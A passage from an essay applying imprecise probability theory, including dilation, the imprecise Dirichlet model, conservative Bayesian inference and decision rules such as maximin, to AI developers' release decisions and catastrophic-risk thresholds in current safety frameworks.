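Each distribution separately satisfies the Reflection Principle. For example, in the distribution with x = 0.9, the probability of heads moves to 90% if "X" shows and to 10% if "not X" shows, which average to 50%. The two possible final ranges look identical, but they come from different sets of distributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this reply to Joyce and to Bradley and Steele, among others. The reply works well for someone who reports the whole set of distributions, but not for someone who publishes only the range for heads.

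Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, stress that dilation can't happen if every distribution in the set treats the two events as independent. They say both sides confuse different kinds of independence, and propose a model in which the toss and the announcement are dependent but the announcement doesn't change the estimate for heads. This shows how much the result depends on the choice of model, but it doesn't resolve White's case. If every distribution treats the coin as fair and unrelated to X, the arithmetic above gives heads a probability of x after the announcement. Keeping heads at 50% then means dropping every distribution that gives X a probability other than 50%.

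Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, consider two other ways out, a different rule for updating and a ban on sets that can dilate. The ban would be expensive. Take the two safeguards that each fail in exactly 10% of attacks and may or may not fail together. Here is the chance that the second fails, once we know what the first did:

| First safeguard | Lowest chance that the second fails | Highest chance that the second fails |
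|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 10% | 10% |
| Failed | 0% | 100% |
| Held | 0% | 11.1% |

This is also dilation, since either result makes the 10% less precise, but here it seems right. A developer that learns its first safeguard has failed should worry that the second failed for the same reason. Banning such a set would mean forbidding the developer from admitting that it doesn't know how the failures are related.

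Wheeler notes in *Moving Beyond Sets of Probabilities* that the theory of lower previsions, which uses prices instead of probabilities, avoids several other anomalies of updating but not this one. So a wider range after an investigation doesn't show that the developer made a mistake, and readers should ask which unknown connection widened it.

### The imprecise Dirichlet model

The standard repair for inertia begins with a judgement about how releases are related. The best-known such judgement is exchangeability, which De Cooman and Quaeghebeur work out for sets of desirable gambles. Someone who judges releases exchangeable thinks their order doesn't matter, so they will swap a bet on "a catastrophe, then a safe release" for a bet on "a safe release, then a catastrophe".

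Exchangeability alone isn't enough. Suppose someone is certain that exactly one of the next 101 releases will be catastrophic but has no idea which. The order doesn't matter to them, yet after 100 safe releases they are sure the last one will be catastrophic.

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model adds the missing limit on stubbornness. For an event that either happens or doesn't, it admits all the Beta distributions for which α + β equals a fixed number s. The starting probability can be anything between 0 and 1, but each opinion rests on only s imaginary releases. After y catastrophes in n releases, the bounds are

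y / (n + s) and (y + s) / (n + s).

The lower bound treats all the imaginary releases as safe, and the upper bound treats them all as catastrophes. With s = 2, the bounds after n safe releases are 0 and 2/(n + 2), so after 198 safe releases the upper bound is 2/200, or 1%. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule, which comes from spreading belief evenly over the possible rates, gives a single figure of 1/200, or 0.5%, midway between the bounds.

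The imprecise model has an advantage over Laplace's rule because its upper bound stays the same when someone redescribes the outcomes. Suppose the developer splits "catastrophe" into catastrophes from misalignment and catastrophes from misuse. Laplace's rule then adds one imaginary release for each of three outcomes, and the total probability of catastrophe nearly doubles, from 1/200 to 2/201. The imprecise model gives an upper bound of 2/200 with either description. Bradley argues more generally that some imprecise models do better than single probabilities at combining coherence, learning and insensitivity to how a problem is presented.

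Nothing in the evidence determines s, though, and the answer is roughly proportional to it when n is large:

| s | Upper bound after 198 safe releases | Safe releases needed for an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 999 |
| 2 | 1% | 1,998 |
| 10 | 4.8% | 9,990 |

Statisticians commonly set s to 1 or 2, which lets a modest amount of data dominate. That is convenient for survey results but hard to defend for catastrophes. A developer could also choose a small s because it prefers the resulting bounds, so it should fix s before the releases it wants to count as evidence, and publish the value.

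The lower bound stays at zero until the first catastrophe, however many near misses there are. Suppose 20 of the 198 releases led to serious incidents that people contained. With s = 2, the upper probability of an incident is 22/200, and the upper probability that an incident becomes a catastrophe is 2/22. Their product is 2/200 again, so splitting the same record into two steps doesn't lower the upper bound. If the developer also stages 200 incidents in a laboratory and contains every one, the upper probability that an incident becomes a catastrophe falls to 2/222, and the product falls to about 0.1%. This tenfold reduction is justified only if staged incidents resemble real ones.

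### When the trials are not alike

The formula treats every release as another draw from the same urn, but AI developers keep changing the systems they release. Makers of self-driving cars face a milder version of this problem because they update the software during testing. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, used models of how software reliability grows to study how often human drivers took over from the car in 51 months of Waymo's public road tests. Catastrophes, unlike these driver takeovers, are too infrequent to show a trend.

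It is worse if the feared event needs a capability that no model has had so far. Suppose only a model that can design a new pathogen could cause a certain kind of catastrophe. Releases without that ability would have been safe however dangerous the ability is, so their record can't change anyone's view of what happens once a model has it. (This is a narrower version of the claim that the record so far fits rival worldviews equally well.) The developer should count only the releases that had the ability:

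| Safe releases of models with the ability, out of 198 | Upper bound for the next model with the ability (s = 2) |
|---|---|
| 198 | 1% |
| 18 | 10% |
| 0 | 100% |

If no earlier model had the ability and the developer thinks there is at most a 30% chance that the next one will, the developer's upper bound for this kind of catastrophe is 30%. The developer would learn more from testing the next model for the ability than from any number of further safe releases of weaker models.

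Developers also have to decide what counts as a trial. No company will make 1,998 releases, but a popular model has billions of conversations, and counting those gives an upper bound of a few in a billion per conversation. The next year will also contain billions of conversations, however. With s = 2, after n safe trials the upper probability of at least one catastrophe in the next n is

1 − (n + 1) / (2(2n + 1)),

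which is about 75% when n is large. Laplace's rule gives about 50%. Counting smaller units makes each one look safer without making the next year look safe, so a safe year can't by itself support a low risk for another year as busy.

Developers may also think of a new route to catastrophe after the tests are over. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, argues that inertia can make people's beliefs depend on whether they became aware of a possibility before or after getting their evidence. Two developers with identical test results could then report different bounds because one thought of the danger before the tests and the other after, which Xu finds hard to accept.

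### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers who assess self-driving cars have another way to avoid both vacuous bounds and a fully specified prior, called conservative Bayesian inference. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* applies it to the problem that road testing alone would take an infeasible number of miles to demonstrate a very low accident rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that an assessor states only the part of a prior they can justify. Infinitely many complete priors fit that partial statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the most pessimistic conclusion after the tests.

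In an example with invented numbers, an assessor is 90% confident that the chance of a catastrophe is at most 1 in 10,000 for each of a developer's releases, and makes no other judgment. Before any releases, the worst prior consistent with that judgment puts the other 10% on certain catastrophe, so the upper probability of catastrophe is about 10%.

After 198 safe releases, certain catastrophe is no longer possible. A rate of 1 in 10 would be alarming, but it would almost certainly have caused a catastrophe by now. A rate of 1 in 5,000 would easily have survived the record but adds little risk. The worst place for the remaining 10% turns out to be a rate of about 1 in 188, and the assessor's upper probability for the next release is then

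(0.9 × 0.9999¹⁹⁸ × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.9947¹⁹⁸ × 0.0053) / (0.9 × 0.9999¹⁹⁸ + 0.1 × 0.9947¹⁹⁸) ≈ 0.0003,

or 0.03%. These are the results of the different methods from the same 198 safe releases:

| Starting point | Probability of a catastrophe at the next release |
|---|---|
| Laplace's even spread | 0.5% |
| Imprecise Dirichlet model, s = 2 | 0 to 1% |
| 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | At most 0.03% |
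| 50% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | At most 0.15% |

The method avoids inertia because every prior it considers gives the low rates at least a fixed minimum probability, so a safe record can make the higher rates less probable. It is also easy to review, since a critic has to examine only one confidence figure instead of a full prior distribution.

However, most of the improvement over the Dirichlet model comes from that figure. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less road testing for cars. Prior information, such as knowledge from earlier vehicle programmes, can justify it in principle. For an AI developer, that knowledge would come from earlier, weaker models, which may have lacked the dangerous ability altogether. If the developer can't defend any confidence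 figure for the new model, the worst-case prior puts all its probability on a high rate, and the upper bound returns to 100%.

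## Whether a range can guide a decision to release a model

A developer usually has to decide about a release before its bounds have narrowed. Take the developer with four gambles, whose bounds on a catastrophe are 0.00025 and 0.02. Suppose releasing a model is worth 1 if there is no catastrophe and −100 if there is one, while holding it back is worth 0. If the probability of a catastrophe is p, the expected value of release is

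(1 − p) × 1 − p × 100 = 1 − 101p,

which is positive when p is below 1/101, or about 0.0099. The developer's range lies on both sides of that figure:

| Probability of a catastrophe | Expected value of release |
|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 0.975 |
| 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.0099 | 0 |
| 0.02 | −1.02 |

The colleague with a single probability of 0.005 releases the model. For the developer, release isn't a desirable gamble, because some distributions in its credal set give release a negative expected value. But the developer doesn't prefer holding back either. That would mean accepting the opposite gamble, which loses 1 if all goes well and gains 100 in a catastrophe, and other distributions in the set give that gamble a negative expected value. Singh and colleagues explain that a credal set ranks only some pairs of options, so whoever has to act must add a rule for the rest.

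### The main rules

Maximin chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. That value is −1.02 for release and 0 for holding back, so the developer holds back. The best-known defence of this rule is from the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who derived it from conditions on preferences in 1989, much as Savage had done for expected utility.

Walley defended a more permissive rule called maximality. It rejects an option only if a single alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Neither release nor holding back beats the other in this way, so the developer may do either. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended E-admissibility, which permits any option that is best under at least one distribution. Release is best at 0.005 and holding back is best at 0.015, so this rule also permits both.

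Walley's maximality and Levi's E-admissibility can disagree when there is a third option. Suppose the developer could release the model only to vetted customers, which is worth 0.4 without a catastrophe and −50 with one. Full release is better than this whenever p is below about 1.2%, and holding back is better whenever p is above about 0.8%. The limited release is therefore never the best option, so E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality keeps it, because neither alternative is better across the whole range. Defenders of E-admissibility can point out that tossing a fair coin between full release and holding back is slightly better than the limited release, since it is worth 0.5 on average without a catastrophe and −50 with one, but few people would want a company to make this decision by tossing a coin.

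The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951, which scores each option by

w × (lowest expected value) + (1 − w) × (highest expected value),

where w measures how cautious the person is. In this example, the developer releases the model if w is below about 0.489. At w = 0.5 the score is −0.023, so it only just holds back.

For the choice between full release and holding back, each rule comes down to comparing a different figure with 0.99%:

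| Rule | Figure that must be below 0.99% to permit release | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Upper probability (2%) | Hold back |
| Maximality or E-admissibility | Lower probability (0.025%) | Either |
| Hurwicz, w = 0.5 | Midpoint (1.01%) | Hold back, narrowly |
| Single probability | Best estimate (0.5%) | Release |

A reader who took the middle of the range to be the geometric mean of its bounds, about 0.22%, would release the model, but one who used the ordinary midpoint would not.

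### Permission to do as one likes

A company that earns money from releases will presumably release the model whenever a rule permits both options. Maximality and E-admissibility would forbid this only if the company's lower probability of catastrophe rose above 0.99%. A developer whose lower probability is still zero may therefore release any model under these rules, even if a catastrophe would be a billion times as bad as the release is good. It also has a reason not to look for evidence of danger. The same freedom to choose either option lets people with ranges turn down both of Elga's bets.

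Levi's partial answer was to add a tie-breaker. Among the options that pass the first test, the person chooses the one whose worst outcome is least bad. Here that option is holding back, whose worst outcome is 0, compared with −100 for release. This removes the permissiveness but makes the rule much more cautious, because the tie-breaker ignores how unlikely the worst outcome is.

A defender of maximality can also reply that failing to reject an option is different from justifying it. The developer's gambles don't support release over holding back. Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. A developer with a range of 0.025% to 2% and these payoffs could explain why it chose to take the risk, but it couldn't honestly claim that its evidence had settled that question. Its statement would be more candid as a result, though this wouldn't prevent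 the release.

### Caution that blocks safety work

Maximin has the opposite problem. Suppose the model is already in use and the developer could add an automated monitor at a cost of 0.01. The monitor would probably catch a lot of misuse, but it is itself an AI system with broad access, so the developer thinks it could multiply the chance of a catastrophe by anything from 0.2 to 1.1. The lowest expected value without the monitor is −1.02. With it, the lowest is

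1 − 101 × 0.022 − 0.01 = −1.232,

so maximin rejects the monitor. Yet if the chance of a catastrophe is 2%, the monitor could improve the expected value by as much as 1.61 and worsen it by at most 0.21.

Tests could reverse this result by showing that the monitor reduces the risk at least slightly, and asking for them is reasonable. But the model runs without the monitor during testing. A developer that applied maximin to every new safeguard could keep familiar safeguards that work badly.

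The release example also makes caution look easier than it is, because it assumes that holding back is worth exactly 0. If the model would have helped defenders find security flaws, or if a less careful competitor would fill the gap, holding back also has a range of expected values. If the lowest of these were −1.5, maximin would favour release. Whether maximin favours release therefore depends heavily on which dangers of inaction the developer counts.

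Anthropic makes this kind of argument in its February 2026 policy. It says that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That could be right, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to continue. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) warn that if the baseline includes competitors' expected models, every company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Anthropic's policy provides some protection against this, since its board and an oversight trust must approve a Risk Report if comparisons with competitors play a major part in the decision to proceed.

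### What the range leaves to the decision-maker

A defender of single probabilities will say that using a range only moves the guesswork, since the colleague had to choose 0.005 and the developer has to choose a rule. Someone who uses the Hurwicz rule with w = 0.24 will make the same choice as the colleague, because 0.005 lies 24% of the way from the lower bound to the upper one. This equivalence doesn't hold for options that pay off in a catastrophe, such as insurance, because their worst case is at the lower bound. If the evidence doesn't determine a probability of 0.005, it doesn't determine a w of 0.24 either.

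This is correct, but it matters who makes the choice. Singh and colleagues propose that the forecaster supply the range and the decision-maker supply the rule for acting on it. If a technical team reports only 0.005, it has in effect decided to release the model before the board or a regulator considers how much caution the public is owed. If the team reports the range, the board or regulator can see that the evidence allows either decision.

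The colleague can reply that caution belongs in the payoffs, so anyone who thinks catastrophes deserve more weight should change −100 to a larger loss and keep the probability fixed. This separates facts from values, whereas a range may mix them, since the developer's caution may have affected which gambles it accepted. But people who agree about how bad a catastrophe would be can still disagree about what to do when its probability is unclear, and changing the payoffs doesn't address that disagreement.

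The range also shows when the choice of rule makes no difference. Let a catastrophe cost L times as much as a safe release is worth. Release then breaks even at a probability of 1/(1 + L), which gives these results:

| Cost of a catastrophe, relative to the value of a safe release | Developer with the range | Colleague with 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 49 times | Release under every distribution | Release |
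| 49 to 199 times | Depends on the rule | Release |
| 199 to 3,999 times | Depends on the rule | Hold back |
| Above 3,999 times | Hold back under every distribution | Hold back |

Suppose a catastrophe would kill a million people and we count each death as a loss of $10 million, or $10 trillion in all. Holding back then has the higher expected value under every distribution in the range if a safe release is worth less than about $2.5 billion, and releasing does if it is worth more than about $204 billion. A range that looks too wide to be useful can therefore settle some decisions without anyone having to defend a single probability.

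Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, reason similarly about cyberattacks. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year, before subtracting any help to defenders. The estimate scales with the total cost of cybercrime, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Even a total of $100 billion gives about $13.6 billion of added harm, far above their $1 billion reference point. Their result for access limited to vetted users changes with the assumed total, so they make strong claims only about public access. The method is sound, but many of their other inputs are their own guesses, and they don't carry the uncertainty in those guesses through the calculation.

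When the rules disagree, the developer can use the gambles, but not the colleague's 0.005, to find what would resolve the disagreement. If the developer could defend lowering its limit on the chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe from 10% to just under 5%, its upper bound would fall below 0.99% and every rule would favour release.

### Fixing the burden of proof in advance

A regulator or a board could choose the rule before anyone knows the range for a particular model. A rule that compares the *upper* probability with a threshold requires developers to show that a model is safe enough, while one that compares the *lower* probability requires critics to show that it is too dangerous. With a threshold of 0.99%, the developer in the example fails the upper test and passes the lower one.

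Koessler and colleagues give a good reason for setting the threshold early: companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that whatever risk they found is acceptable. To counter the temptation to report low estimates, they also suggest asking different assessors about different steps. In this example, one panel could estimate how often incidents happen and another how often they escape containment, so that neither could easily steer the final bound.

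To deal with uncertainty, they suggest a stricter threshold, with a "margin of safety" that is larger for more serious and irreversible harm, rather than a test of one end of a range. This works less well than testing the upper probability. Suppose two developers both have a best estimate of 0.5%, but the first has a range of 0.4% to 0.6% and the second has a range of 0.025% to 2%. Dividing the 0.99% threshold by two makes both fail, and dividing it by 1.5 lets both pass. With a test of the upper probability, only the first developer, which has good evidence, passes.

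A threshold must also be possible to meet. Koessler and colleagues report that, in other industries, the acceptable chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Even the developer's lower bound, 1 in 4,000, is 250 times the most lenient of these. A developer that relied only on its safety record and used the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 would need about two million safe releases to bring its upper bound down to 1 in a million. Strict thresholds borrowed from aviation or nuclear power could therefore block every release for lack of evidence. That may be the right result for a technology that could kill a million people, but a regulator should make that choice openly.

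A middle category would make the test less rigid. For each plant, British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's annual risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between such limits, companies in many industries must keep reducing risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A similar scheme for ranges could permit release when the upper probability is below the threshold and forbid it when the lower probability is above it. If the range contains the threshold, as the developer's does, outsiders would run further tests or the regulator would decide. Koessler and colleagues already suggest such steps for estimates that exceed a threshold, and they think estimates are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision.

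The regulator also has to decide what the threshold covers. Ten releases that each have an upper probability of 0.9% can have a combined upper probability of 9%. US regulators of rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers, then replaced those limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together. For AI, a yearly limit on total risk would prevent a developer from meeting the threshold for each release while the overall risk grew.

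### Which end current frameworks use

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for companies to comply with EU law, comes close to requiring an upper bound on risk, though it doesn't mention one. Companies may express a risk as a range, such as "X-Y%", or in words. They may go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable after including a safety margin, which must take account of uncertainty about the model, the assessment and the safeguards. The natural reading is that the upper end of the range should count, but the margin only has to be "appropriate", and companies write their own acceptance criteria. A developer with a best estimate of 0.5% and an upper bound of 2% could add a margin of half that estimate, reach 0.75% and pass a threshold of 0.99%.

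*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often leave out the margin altogether. It also lists as unsolved how to present estimates that are useful for decisions and still show the uncertainty. Some technical guidance avoids the problem by using single numbers. In an example from *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), an organisation accepts a system because its risk score of 0.18 is below a threshold of 0.25, with no range around the score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company's example, in which safeguards reduce a risk score from 49 to 5, because the company gives no level of confidence and doesn't explain why 5 is acceptable.

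Anthropic's February policy has no numerical threshold for catastrophic risk, so the question of which end of a range counts doesn't arise directly. Its recommendations for the whole industry put the burden of proof on developers, who should make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic's own commitment to that standard depends partly on how close its competitors are. It promises to require a strong argument, and to delay if necessary, when it has clear evidence of a significant lead in developing highly capable models. Otherwise, its chief executive and a designated safety officer normally make the final decision.

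Companies have sometimes acted on the more worrying possibility. Anterola and colleagues note that OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 had reached its "High" threshold for biological risk, but treated the model as if it had. Anthropic made a similar decision for Claude Opus 4. Both companies responded by strengthening safeguards, which costs much less than cancelling a release.

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues propose a rule that uses the lower end of the range. A developer would run a model repeatedly through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and would have to add safeguards if the lower confidence bound on the model's success rate was above zero. This is a statistical bound on a capability, not a lower probability of catastrophe, but it raises the same question about the burden of proof. They chose a bound so that the result would not depend on one lucky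 run. But with the exact method they specify, the lower bound rises above zero after a single success, however many attempts fail, so the rule is equivalent to requiring safeguards after at least one success.

Using the upper bound would give very different results. A model that fails all ten attempts could have a true success rate of up to 31% at the usual 95% confidence level, yet the proposed rule would require nothing of its developer. To show that the rate was below 5%, the developer would need 72 failures in a row. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts, so it passes the proposed test but would fail one that required an upper bound below 5%.
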